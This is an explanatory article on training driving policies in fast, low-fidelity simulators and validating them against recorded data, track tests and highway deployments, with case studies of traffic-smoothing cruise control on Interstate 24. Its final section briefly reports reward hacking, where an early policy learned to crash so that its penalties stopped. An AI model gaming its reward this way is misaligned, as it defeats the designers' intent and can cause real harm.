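# Training driving policies in low-fidelity simulators and validating them with real-world data

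## Simulators, driving policies and levels of real-world evidence

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns an autonomous vehicle's observations into steering and acceleration or a planned path. Developers often train it in a simulator before it controls a car. Some simulators render whole towns with weather and pedestrians. Low-fidelity simulators leave out much of reality, such as camera images, tyre physics or other lanes, to run faster, and a fast one can simulate years of driving in a few minutes. Simulated driving alone does not show how the policy will behave on a real street, so developers check it against real-world data from recorded traffic, reconstructions of real places, test tracks and public roads.

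*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of simulators for training back to ALVINN, a road-following neural network from 1988. Simulators have since become much faster, and researchers can now test against large public collections of recorded traffic.

### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes the stages of a conventional self-driving system. Perception software turns camera, radar and lidar (laser scanner) signals into a picture of lanes, obstacles and traffic lights. A planner picks a path, and a controller calculates the steering and speed needed to follow it. A driving policy may replace the planner alone or all of these stages.

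A policy that replaces only the planner takes objects as its input. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains one in an object-level simulator, which represents traffic as boxes, lanes and signals instead of sensor data. At each step, the policy receives its own vehicle's speed, size, heading, steering and acceleration, and the relative position of a goal. It also receives up to 20 other road users within 50 metres and up to 200 nearby pieces of road. It then chooses from a fixed set of control commands. The network is small, with about 3.5 million parameters.

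An end-to-end policy plans a trajectory from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(τ | I, C), where I is the images, C is context such as the car's speed and a navigation command, and τ is the trajectory, a list of future positions and headings (x, y, θ). A controller carries out the first moment of the trajectory, and then the policy plans again from new images. This is a closed loop because the policy's actions determine what it observes next.

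On a real car, an object-level policy gets its boxes from perception software, and Kiran and colleagues note that uncertainty in perception carries through to every later stage. Object-level simulators normally supply exact boxes, so a policy can do well in one without ever receiving input in which a vehicle is misplaced or missing.

### How policies learn

Imitation learning fits a network to recordings of human driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source urban driving simulator of the same name and used about 14 hours of human driving recorded in it. Each example paired a camera image and a command, such as a right turn at the next junction, with the driver's action, which the network learned to predict. Recordings of competent drivers contain few mistakes, and so few examples of recovering from them. Rowe and colleagues describe how errors then compound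 when a small error takes the car somewhere no human driver went, where the policy's next choice is worse.

Reinforcement learning trains by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the CARLA experiments, the reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and overlap onto the pavement or the opposite lane. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trains TerraZero's policies, runs the current policy and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, within limits. If ρ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old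 one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage more than 20% above its old value does not increase this objective further in that round, which limits how much one lucky batch of driving can change the policy.

This method needs a great deal of driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped at 10 million steps because of the computation required, and they called that limited by the standards of the field. At ten steps per second, it is about 12 days of non-stop driving. Rowe and colleagues put the requirement for self-play in the billions. One billion steps at the same rate is about 27,800 hours, or 3.2 years. That is about 22 times the amount of human driving in nuPlan, a dataset and benchmark with 1,282 hours collected in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos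 and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). Recordings would not be a substitute, because the policy has to try its own actions and experience the results. An untrained policy steers more or less at random and has to collide to learn about collisions. According to Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the damage from such exploration is why researchers typically do not put these policies directly on real vehicles.

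Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. Every vehicle then contributes experience, and the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Self-play also produces many conflicts that are rare in recordings of human driving, without anyone scripting them. The drawback is that the policy becomes expert at driving among copies of itself. Wu and colleagues warn of degenerate outcomes in which identical drivers settle into perfectly symmetric behaviour, and they mix rule-based cars and pedestrians into the traffic to prevent this.

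Domain randomization varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. In every episode (one simulated run), TerraZero draws new vehicle dimensions, reward weights, and scaling factors for throttle, steering, acceleration and speed. The policy receives the reward weights and scaling factors among its inputs, so it can adapt to the vehicle it is driving. Designers hope that a real car will fall somewhere inside the simulated range, but that range includes only the properties they thought to vary. For example, if every simulated car responds to commands immediately, randomizing the car's length will not prepare the policy for a real car that responds late.

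### Four kinds of fidelity

Zhang and colleagues describe a hard trade-off between a simulator's fidelity and its efficiency. But fidelity has several parts, and a simulator can be crude in one and good in another.

Sensor fidelity concerns the input a policy receives. Low-fidelity simulators provide lists of boxes. Gigapixel, the simulator of Rowe and colleagues, draws those boxes as plain cuboids seen from the driver's position. CARLA renders textured streets with a game engine, and other systems reconstruct camera views from recordings of real places.

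Vehicle dynamics describe how the car responds to commands. Many simulators use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. The model computes the car's path from its speed and steering angle and assumes the tyres don't slip. TerraZero adds tyre cornering forces, but only for trucks.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to judge. The simplest option is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. Reactive traffic responds to the tested vehicle, most often using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how a driver accelerates based on the vehicle ahead. An IDM car speeds up towards a preferred speed when the road is free, and brakes harder when the gap ahead is smaller or closing faster. IDM does not control steering, so nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre of their lane.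 Montali and colleagues judge that replayed road users look much more aggressive than real ones, because they never give way, and that IDM drivers are too accommodating. Their Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) scores simulated road users rather than driving policies. Entrants simulate up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds, and the score reflects how probable the recorded behaviour of the real road users is under the simulation.

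The remaining kind concerns maps and rules. CARLA's first release had two hand-built towns with 2.9 and 1.4 km of road, and Karnchanachari and colleagues criticize simulators of this type for unrealistic maps and traffic. A simulator can also have real roads but unrealistic rules. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses recorded Waymo scenes but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and each scene lasts nine seconds.

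The table compares five simulators, including two that come up again below. Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) is built on Waymo's recordings, and HUGSIM (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a photorealistic simulator.

| Simulator | Sensors | Vehicle dynamics | Other road users | Maps and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017 release) | Rendered camera images | Game-engine physics | Simple lane-following rules | Two invented towns with lights and speed limits |
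| nuPlan | Object boxes for most planners | Bicycle model | Log replay, or IDM for vehicles only | Detailed maps of four cities, with traffic lights |
| Waymax | None | Bicycle model or direct displacement | Log replay, IDM or the user's own model | Real roads and lights from Waymo recordings |
| TerraZero | None | Separate model for each class of road user | Copies of the policy plus scripted road users | Real and invented maps; penalties for breaking rules |
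| HUGSIM | Photorealistic images of real streets | A controller follows the planned points | IDM or deliberately aggressive drivers | Real streets from four datasets |

### What crude simulation buys in speed

According to Wu and colleagues, simulators that render images, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second. They measure the speed of object-level simulators in agent-steps, counting one for each vehicle or other controlled road user at each time step. The last column below is one billion divided by the rate, assuming 30 frames per second for CARLA.

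| Simulator | Hardware | Steps per second | Time for one billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | One instance | about 30 frames | 386 days |
| Gigapixel, cuboid images | One GPU | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Waymax | One server GPU | 319,000 | 52 minutes |
| Gigaflow | Eight server GPUs | 530,000 | 31 minutes |
| TerraZero | One server GPU | 1.3 million | 13 minutes |
| TerraZero | Eight server GPUs | 2.8 million | 6 minutes |

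A CARLA frame and an agent-step are different units. If a scene holds 50 controlled vehicles, 1.3 million agent-steps per second amount to 26,000 simulated moments per second, nearly 900 times CARLA's rate instead of 43,000 times. Agent-steps are still the more useful count for self-play, because each vehicle supplies training data. Speed also depends on the set-up. The paper on GPUDrive, another object-level simulator, reports roughly a million steps per second when the simulator runs very many scenes at once, but Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 in what they consider a realistic configuration. They work for Applied Intuition, which built TerraZero, a competitor to GPUDrive.

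Rendering also accounts for only part of the training time. When Rowe and colleagues attached a large end-to-end network to Gigapixel, computing the policy's decisions and updates took most of the time, so a faster renderer would have helped little.

### Six levels of evidence

Evidence that a simulator-trained policy works comes at six levels, ordered from least to most like ordinary driving: another simulator, recorded real scenes, photorealistic reconstruction of real scenes, a track or vehicle-in-the-loop test, supervised driving on public roads, and driverless operation. Every level except the first counts as high-fidelity validation. A field test is one in which the policy controls a physical vehicle on a track or road.

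#### Another simulator

Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal that it has learned to exploit a quirk of the one it trained in, but not problems that arise from something both simulators leave out. If neither models wet roads, neither will show that a policy brakes too late in the rain.

#### Recorded real scenes

In nuPlan, a scene starts from a recorded moment. The policy then drives, while other road users either repeat their recorded movements or follow IDM. The score is a weighted average of safety margin, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalty factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. One serious collision can reduce a scene's score to zero. Waymax offers similar closed-loop tests on Waymo's nine-second recordings and is fast enough for training too.

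Recordings of ordinary driving contain mostly easy situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include construction sites, crashed cars, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scored 92 out of 100 on common nuPlan scenes and 42 on InterPlan, the best InterPlan result among the standard planners tested. A planner that combines rules with a language model has since scored 74 on InterPlan, according to *RAD-LAD* (2026).

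NAVSIM runs this kind of test on camera-based policies. The policy receives real images from one recorded moment and produces a four-second plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) replaced the older practice of scoring plans by their distance from the human driver's path. In KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), the organisers give an example of how distance can mislead. If the recorded driver was travelling at 100 km/h, a plan that slows to 70 km/h in the same lane has an average error of 18.75 m, while a plan that swerves 1.8 m off the road has an average error of 0.90 m. A simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve zero. However, the policy never has to deal with the results of its own plan, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM therefore misses long interactions and compounding errors.

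Recorded scenes produce false failures as well. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. Twenty were simulation faults, such as a car that started off the road or an object that appeared from nowhere. In eight more, IDM cars drove with unrealistic recklessness, for example by running a red light. Six were collisions with pedestrians, whose recorded movements nuPlan always replays, and four were collisions at merges, where IDM cars ignore a vehicle in the next lane even as the lanes join. The remaining 13 were plain planner errors. In Wu and colleagues' results, replaying the human driver's own route scores only 82 in IDM traffic, ten points below PDM-Closed, presumably because the simulated cars no longer move as the real ones did around the human.

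nuPlan also excludes night and heavy rain, and its object tracks are computed from future as well as past data, so they are cleaner than a moving car could produce. Testers using recorded scenes cannot measure how a policy copes with poor perception unless they add the errors themselves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces IDM with learned road users to make interactions more human, but it does not address the other weaknesses.

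#### Photorealistic reconstruction of real scenes

Software can rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and draw what the cameras would show from a new position. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. HUGSIM uses it to build over 400 closed-loop scenarios from more than 70 recorded sequences. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, draws new camera images after every action. Its 2026 challenge tests policies on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. KE:SAI, one of the organisers, reports that entries must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to plan ten times a second, which rules out policies too large or slow for a car.

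A newer version of NAVSIM lies between plain recordings and AlpaSim. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) prepare views up to 2 m to either side of the recorded route before testing. They then give most weight to the views nearest to where the policy's first plan would have led. Across 83 planners, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. Both the new scores and nuPlan's come from simulation, so the correlation does not show whether either predicts performance on a road.

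The pictures are trustworthy only near the original route. Zhou and colleagues show that lane markings bend badly when earlier methods render the road from the side, and their own system constrains the ground to flat patches to reduce this. AlpaSim's challenge keeps the car within 4 m of the recorded path, as *Argus* (2026) explains, and other road users repeat their recorded movements. The challenge therefore can't reveal whether a policy would wander further or provoke a reaction from another driver. *Cam2Sim* (2026) directly compares one real drive with a CARLA copy and a photorealistic copy of it, but the drive covers 450 m of a single residential street in Munich.

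#### Track or vehicle-in-the-loop test

Tests with a physical car include real tyres, actuators and delays, which the software levels only approximate, and an onboard computer that must run the policy in real time. On a closed track, engineers stage the other traffic. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves while a computer simulates the traffic around it. Both methods let engineers repeat dangerous situations safely, but they cannot reveal failures in situations that nobody thought to stage. Hired drivers and simulated cars may also behave differently from ordinary drivers on public roads.

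#### Supervised driving on public roads

Tests on public roads expose a policy to road users who are not part of the experiment. A safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes control when necessary, which is called an intervention. Each intervention cuts the experiment short, so nobody learns whether the policy would have crashed or recovered. A nervous safety driver will also intervene more often than a relaxed one, which makes the same policy look worse. Cao and colleagues describe real-world evaluation as costly, risky and impossible to reproduce. Two policies never meet the same traffic, and a test of modest length will probably contain none of the rare events that matter most.

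#### Driverless operation

When there is no safety driver to correct the policy's mistakes, the driving record shows actual harm and actual completed journeys. It still cannot reveal events too rare to show up in the distance driven, or weaknesses that appear only on streets or in weather where the operator does not permit driving. A good safety record also reflects the whole system rather than the learned policy alone, because a driverless car also relies on perception software, fallback rules and often remote assistance.

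### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real vehicle. For a measure m, such as the percentage of runs that end in a collision, the gap can be expressed as a difference, m(real) − m(sim), or as a ratio, m(real) / m(sim). If a policy collides in 1% of simulated runs and 3% of track runs, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If successes are counted instead, the rates are 99% and 97%, which still differ by 2 points, but the ratio is 0.98. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares failures or successes. Both forms require the same measure in simulation and on the real vehicle, so the gap can't be calculated from a benchmark score that has no counterpart on the road.

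Fu and colleagues measured how changing the surrounding traffic affects a policy's collision rate, although both sides of their comparison were simulated. They used reinforcement learning in Waymax to train a policy among IDM cars. It collided in 6.50% of test runs with IDM traffic and in 25.15% with log replay, 3.9 times as often. They attribute this to IDM cars stopping for the policy, which gives it little reason to learn to avoid them. A policy trained among replayed cars collided in 4.91% of runs with IDM traffic and in 8.67% with log replay, 1.8 times as often. Some of the log-replay collisions are artefacts, since a replayed car will drive into a vehicle that a human would have avoided. But both policies faced the same replayed traffic, and the one trained among IDM cars collided nearly three times as often.

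## Traffic-smoothing cruise control, from a one-lane simulator to four highway cars

On 6 August 2021, four Toyota RAV4s drove along Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, while a policy trained in a one-lane simulator controlled their speed. The policy was meant to save fuel for both the RAV4s and the drivers behind them by smoothing stop-and-go traffic. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) first described the project in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*. Their longer paper, *From Sim to Real* (2024), describes every step from the recorded data to the road. The group also released the data, the simulator and the trained policy.

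### Stop-and-go waves

Stop-and-go waves form in dense traffic when a driver brakes slightly and the next one reacts a little late and brakes harder. The slowdown grows as it passes back along the line, until cars far behind stop for no visible reason. The waves move against the direction of travel at about 15 km/h (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000, *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*). Every car that passes through a wave brakes and accelerates again, which burns more fuel than steady driving.

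A line of cars is string-stable if a disturbance shrinks from the first car to the last, and string-unstable if it grows. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and found all seven string-unstable. When seven identical cars followed a leader that slowed by 6 mph, the disturbance grew by an average of about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph at the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off.

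A car that keeps a larger gap can absorb some of the braking ahead of it instead of passing it on. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui et al., 2017) demonstrated this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round. Waves appeared in every run without any obstacle. Once a single car switched to a wave-damping controller, the waves faded, fuel use fell by up to 40% and the flow of cars rose by up to 15%. Drivers on the track could not change lanes, but on a highway they can move into the gap that the controlled car needs.

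### Replaying real drives in one lane

Researchers conventionally prepare for a highway test by simulating the whole road and adjusting the simulation until its traffic resembles real traffic. Lee, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing Controllers*, did this with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and noted that it does not produce stop-and-go waves by itself. Data for calibration is also limited. Sensors in the road surface record counts and speeds at fixed points, and cameras usually cover short stretches, so neither gives a good estimate of how fast the waves travel or how often they occur. The computer would also have to simulate thousands of vehicles for a congested 14 km stretch.

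Lichtlé and colleagues instead collected data from one car driving in traffic. Their drivers repeatedly drove a 14.5 km stretch of the highway at different times of day and levels of congestion. *The I-24 Trajectory Dataset* (Nice, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2021) contains the car's speed, acceleration and position, as well as its distance from the vehicle ahead and their relative speed. The group trained on the westbound drives, which had more congestion: 60 trajectories covering 772 km in 8.8 hours. That averages 88 km/h, so much of the driving was in free-flowing traffic. They kept the fast parts because traffic often sped up quickly after a jam, and the policy had to handle the change.

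In the simulator, a lead vehicle repeats one of these drives exactly, followed by the controlled car and then at least five simulated human drivers. This is log replay, so the lead vehicle can't react to the policy. That matters less here than it would for a replayed car approaching from behind or merging from the side, because drivers seldom change speed in response to the car behind them. The simulated drivers behind the controlled car do react. With half a dozen vehicles, the simulator ran 2,000 steps per second, each covering 0.1 seconds, which is 200 times real time.

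Lichtlé and colleagues used the instrumented car's own path as the leader in the simulator, because the car rarely changed lanes and its path was therefore continuous. They discarded the recorded data on the vehicle ahead of it because other cars kept cutting in. Whether someone cuts in depends partly on the size of the gap, and the policy would keep a different gap from the human driver's. As a result, the simulator contained no lane changes.

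### Simulated drivers that amplify waves

The human drivers behind the controlled car follow the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets each car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* is the gap the driver wants:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed and Δv is how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead. The last term of the first equation vanishes on an empty road and dominates when the gap falls well below s*.

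| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the one-lane simulator |
|---|---|---|
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| v₀ | Preferred speed on an empty road | 45 m/s |
| δ | How acceleration tails off near v₀ | 4 |
| s₀ | Gap when stationary | 2 m |
| T | Time gap to the vehicle ahead | Not stated; 1 s in the group's earlier SUMO model |

With T at 1 second, a driver at a steady 10 m/s wants a gap of 12 metres. If the car is closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s, the desired gap rises by 15.5 metres, so the driver brakes early. The simulator also adds a little random noise to every acceleration.

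The simulated drivers had to be string-unstable, because if they damped waves, a disturbance would fade with or without the controlled car, and the policy would have nothing to learn. Lichtlé and colleagues chose a and b so that waves grow below 18 m/s (65 km/h), and checked this by simulating cars on a ring road.

Stability can also be worked out from the formula. Lee and colleagues measure how strongly a driver's acceleration responds to small changes. Let α₁ be the response to the gap, α₃ the response to the speed difference (speed ahead minus own speed), and α₂ equal to α₃ minus the response to the driver's own speed. The line is string-stable if

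α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

For the parameters of their SUMO model at 10 m/s, α₁ is about 0.23, α₂ is 0.96 and α₃ is 0.72. The left-hand side is about −0.06, so waves grow. Treiber and colleagues found that traffic is less stable when drivers keep shorter time gaps or are willing to brake harder.

Real drivers also amplify waves, as the ring-road experiment showed. But the group did not fit a and b to drivers on Interstate 24, so the rate at which waves grow in the simulated platoon is partly a design choice. How much fuel a wave-damping car can save depends on that rate.

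### Observations, actions and reward

The policy receives the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, all supplied by the RAV4's factory sensors. Because it has no information about traffic further ahead, Lichtlé and colleagues do not expect it to smooth slow waves spread over a long distance. The policy never changes lanes. It outputs an acceleration between −3.0 and 1.5 m/s², though the 2022 paper gives wider limits of −4.5 and 2.6 m/s².

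The reward at each step is

r = 1 − c₀E − c₁a² − c₂P

where E is the controlled car's rate of fuel use and a is now its acceleration. P equals 1 when the gap is under 7 metres, over 120 metres or less than one second of driving time, and 0 otherwise. Without P, the best way to save fuel would be to stop. The weights are c₀ = 1 hour per gallon, c₁ = 0.002 and c₂ = 2. Braking at the full 3 m/s² therefore costs only 0.018 through the acceleration term, less than a hundredth of the gap penalty, so most of the pressure to drive smoothly comes from the fuel term.

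That term is itself a model. Lee and colleagues simulated a RAV4's engine and gearbox in detail, using a program called Autonomie, and fitted a short formula to the results. On standard driving cycles, the formula's fuel estimates averaged 1.0% below Autonomie's. This difference is small, but it was measured against another model rather than against fuel burned on the road.

The reward leaves out the fuel used by the cars behind, even though reducing it was part of the aim. Lichtlé and colleagues tried including it but got better results when the reward depended only on the controlled car. A car that avoids hard braking and acceleration to increase its own reward also gives the driver behind a steadier car to follow.

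The group trained the policy with PPO and an asymmetric critic. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward still to come, and PPO evaluates each action against that prediction. A training run lasts 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The same speeds and gap may occur at step 10, with 990 rewards to come, or at step 990, with only 10. A critic given only those three readings cannot distinguish the two cases, and its errors make training noisier. The group therefore also gave it the elapsed time, distance travelled and fuel used. The real car does not need this extra information because the critic is used only during training.

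### Fuel savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues compared the policy with an IDM driver in the same place in the line. With the policy, the controlled car travelled 16% further per gallon, which means it used about 14% less fuel for the same journey. The platoon travelled 10% further per gallon on average. On congested trajectories the average gain was 11%, and most of the benefit came at low speeds.

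Tests with an artificial leader help explain the savings. When the leader's speed swung between 2 and 8 m/s every 15 seconds, the policy kept a larger gap and varied its speed less than an IDM driver did. At low speeds it damped waves lasting up to about 40 seconds each. At higher speeds it damped fewer of the short waves than the IDM driver did.

All the savings above come from trajectories that the policy had trained on. The group held none out for testing and treated the road deployment as the test. They argue that a small network with three inputs is unlikely to memorise this much driving, which is plausible. I think the choice of baseline matters more. The savings are measured against a driver model selected to amplify waves below 18 m/s, and they would have been smaller against a calmer driver who wasted less fuel. The policy also controlled one in six of the cars behind the leader,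 a much larger share than a highway operator could expect soon.

### From the simulator to the car

In training, the car achieved every requested acceleration exactly and at once. The RAV4's control system accepts a target speed instead, and the car takes time to reach it. Lichtlé and colleagues approximated this response as

dv/dt = (v_target − v) / τ

where τ is the car's response time. They then set the target speed to v + ka, where a is the acceleration the policy requests. Substituting this into the equation gives a real acceleration of (k/τ)a, which equals the request when k = τ. Measurements on the car gave a best fit of 0.6 seconds. At 10 m/s, a request for 1 m/s² therefore becomes a target speed of 10.6 m/s. If the true response time were 0.9 seconds, the car would accelerate at only 0.67 m/s². A fuller model in the paper's appendix also has the acceleration itself building up over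 about 0.6 seconds, a delay that the single constant leaves out.

Large gaps caused a different problem. The policy soon learned to stay within 120 metres of the leader, so it stopped gaining experience of longer gaps and its behaviour there deteriorated. At high speed with more than 150 metres of clear road, it slowly braked. On a highway such gaps open whenever the vehicle ahead changes lanes, and the radar reports 250 metres when it detects nothing at all, for example on a sharp bend. The group corrected this by blending the policy's output π with a fixed acceleration:

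a = (1 − c)π + 0.75c, where c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − 120)/10))

and h is the gap in metres. At 100 metres the policy still has 88% of the weight, at 120 metres it has half, and at 150 metres only 5%. Further rules cap the speed at 35 m/s and brake if the car would reach a stationary leader in less than 6.5 seconds.

The final layer is FollowerStopper, a safety controller from the ring-road experiment. It passes on the target speed unchanged when the gap is large. As the gap shrinks, it lowers the command towards the speed of the vehicle ahead and then towards zero. The gaps at which it steps in follow the formula

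x = x₀ + (Δv)² / (2d)

where x₀ is a fixed distance, Δv is the closing speed and d is a rate of braking. If d is 1 m/s², closing at 5 m/s adds 12.5 metres. The group adjusted the settings so that FollowerStopper would override the policy less often. Their 2022 paper credits it with total avoidance of collisions with the vehicle ahead, but the 2024 paper concedes that nobody can fully guarantee safety on a real road. The safety drivers had instructions to switch the system off whenever they had any doubt.

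Before entering traffic, the complete controller had to pass tests in Gazebo, a 3D robotics simulator with different vehicle dynamics and time steps. It followed a leader through abrupt stops, steady accelerations and regular swings in speed, while the group checked its gaps and commands. Three tests with the physical car came next:

- The RAV4 followed a "ghost" vehicle that existed only in software, so a serious error would cause only a virtual collision.
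- On a fast road with little traffic, a passenger read out the policy's target speeds and a human driver tried to match them, ignoring any that seemed unsafe.
- The policy controlled the car itself on a similarly quiet road.

These tests could expose dangerous commands and wiring faults. None of them involved dense traffic, so they gave no evidence about damping waves.

### The road test

The group tested several controllers on 2, 4 and 6 August 2021. This policy ran only on the last day, in three runs that started at 6:45, 7:29 and 8:36 a.m. Eleven cars travelled in one lane, four controlled by the policy and seven driven by people who were told to drive normally. Two of the human-driven cars went first, to record traffic that the policy had not affected. Controlled and human-driven cars then alternated, with an extra human-driven car at the end. Police helped the cars enter the highway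 together, but other vehicles then cut in and out freely. The cars sensed only the vehicle directly ahead, so the group could not count all the vehicles that cut in.

All three runs were safe and smooth. To check whether the policy behaved as it had in simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues replayed the recorded leaders in the simulator and compared the simulated car with the real one. The speeds matched closely, and both cars kept a gap of roughly three seconds, with small differences around lane changes. The matching speeds are weak evidence, because any car following the same leader must travel at about the same speed. The three-second gap is more informative, since the policy could have kept a different one.

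Cut-ins complicated this comparison. The replay assumed that they happened at the same times and left the same gaps as on the road. Where that would have produced a harsher cut-in than the real one, the group adjusted the simulated gap:

h_sim = max(h_sim, min(previous h_sim, h_real))

Suppose the simulated gap was 40 metres just before a cut-in and the real gap just after it was 25 metres. If the replay would leave only 15 metres, the formula raises the gap to 25 metres. The adjustment is reasonable, but it uses information from the drive that the simulation is supposed to predict.

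The same replays gave an estimated fuel saving of 8% for the controlled car, half the figure from training, and small gains for the simulated drivers behind it. Congestion was light that day, which left fewer waves to smooth. The 8% is a simulated result that compares the policy with an IDM driver behind recorded leaders, using the RAV4 fuel formula. The group state that they could not measure the energy improvement on the highway.

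The test therefore confirmed that the policy behaved sensibly, but not that it saved fuel. Confirming the saving would have required a comparison with similar traffic that the policy had not influenced. The two leading cars were meant to provide this comparison, but three runs in light congestion, with an unknown number of other vehicles in the line, were not enough. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that came closer to measuring the effect on traffic. Roadside cameras tracked the vehicles around one car with a hand-designed controller, and speed variance was 50% lower behind that car than in front of it.

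### Lane changes and larger gaps

The missing lane changes could affect the result. A car that cuts in uses up the space the policy was keeping to absorb the next slow-down, and may force the policy's car to brake. Drivers behind may also lose patience with a large gap and overtake. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that cut-ins, imperfect actuation and errors in the driver model would probably reduce the savings, and propose adding a lane-change model built from recorded data.

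Members of the group did this in a follow-up, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a new policy that also receives estimates of traffic speeds up to 1 km ahead. They used four trajectories for training and six others for testing, whereas the earlier work had no separate test set. In their lane-change model, the chance that a car cuts in depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead. They fitted both effects to data from Interstate 24. The table gives the simulated gain in miles per gallon for all 200 vehicles over traffic made up entirely of IDM drivers.

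| Test trajectory | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes | 10% controlled, no lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.29% | 6.12% | 7.33% | 8.39% |
| 2 | 7.04% | 9.42% | 10.87% | 12.63% |
| 3 | 9.02% | 7.23% | 14.65% | 14.48% |
| 4 | 9.23% | 8.54% | 15.02% | 13.19% |
| 5 | 17.05% | 8.37% | 22.58% | 15.77% |
| 6 | 19.96% | 15.40% | 28.98% | 18.55% |
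| Average | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

Lane changes reduced the average gain by about a sixth, but the reduction was largest where the potential gain was largest. On trajectory 5, with 4% of cars controlled, lane changes halved the gain. Larger gaps also reduce how many vehicles the road can carry. On trajectory 6, with lane changes and 4% of cars controlled, traffic flow fell by 5%.

This only partly answers the objection. Lane changes were simulated only in evaluation, so the policy could not learn to keep a gap that discourages them. The lane-change model adjusts every cut-in to leave a safe distance, which excludes the most aggressive ones. It also adds the new cars from outside the simulation, so it doesn't count any effect on the lanes they came from. The chance that a vehicle leaves the lane depends only on speed, so a driver stuck behind a car that leaves a large gap is no more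 likely to overtake than any other driver at the same speed. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues concluded that the work needed further field tests, and the wider research team had by then put 100 controlled cars on the same highway.

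## Traffic-smoothing cruise control on 100 cars

In November 2022, the researchers behind the four-car test returned to Interstate 24 with 100 Nissan Rogues. CIRCLES, the consortium that ran the project, hoped that smoothing traffic could cut its energy use by at least 10%. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the policy's training and its results on the road. As in 2021, the policy controlled only each car's speed.

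The team developed two policies. One set the car's acceleration directly and produced a simulated saving of over 15%. The other adjusted the settings of the Rogue's factory cruise control. Only the second ran on the 100 cars, so the road results do not test the 15% figure.

### Revising the reward

Jang and colleagues developed five versions of the policy. In the first, the reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration. A crash ended the penalties, so the policy learned to crash. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The second version added a fixed bonus for every step and a penalty for extreme gaps, but the simulated cars kept crashing and most of the policies made fuel economy worse.

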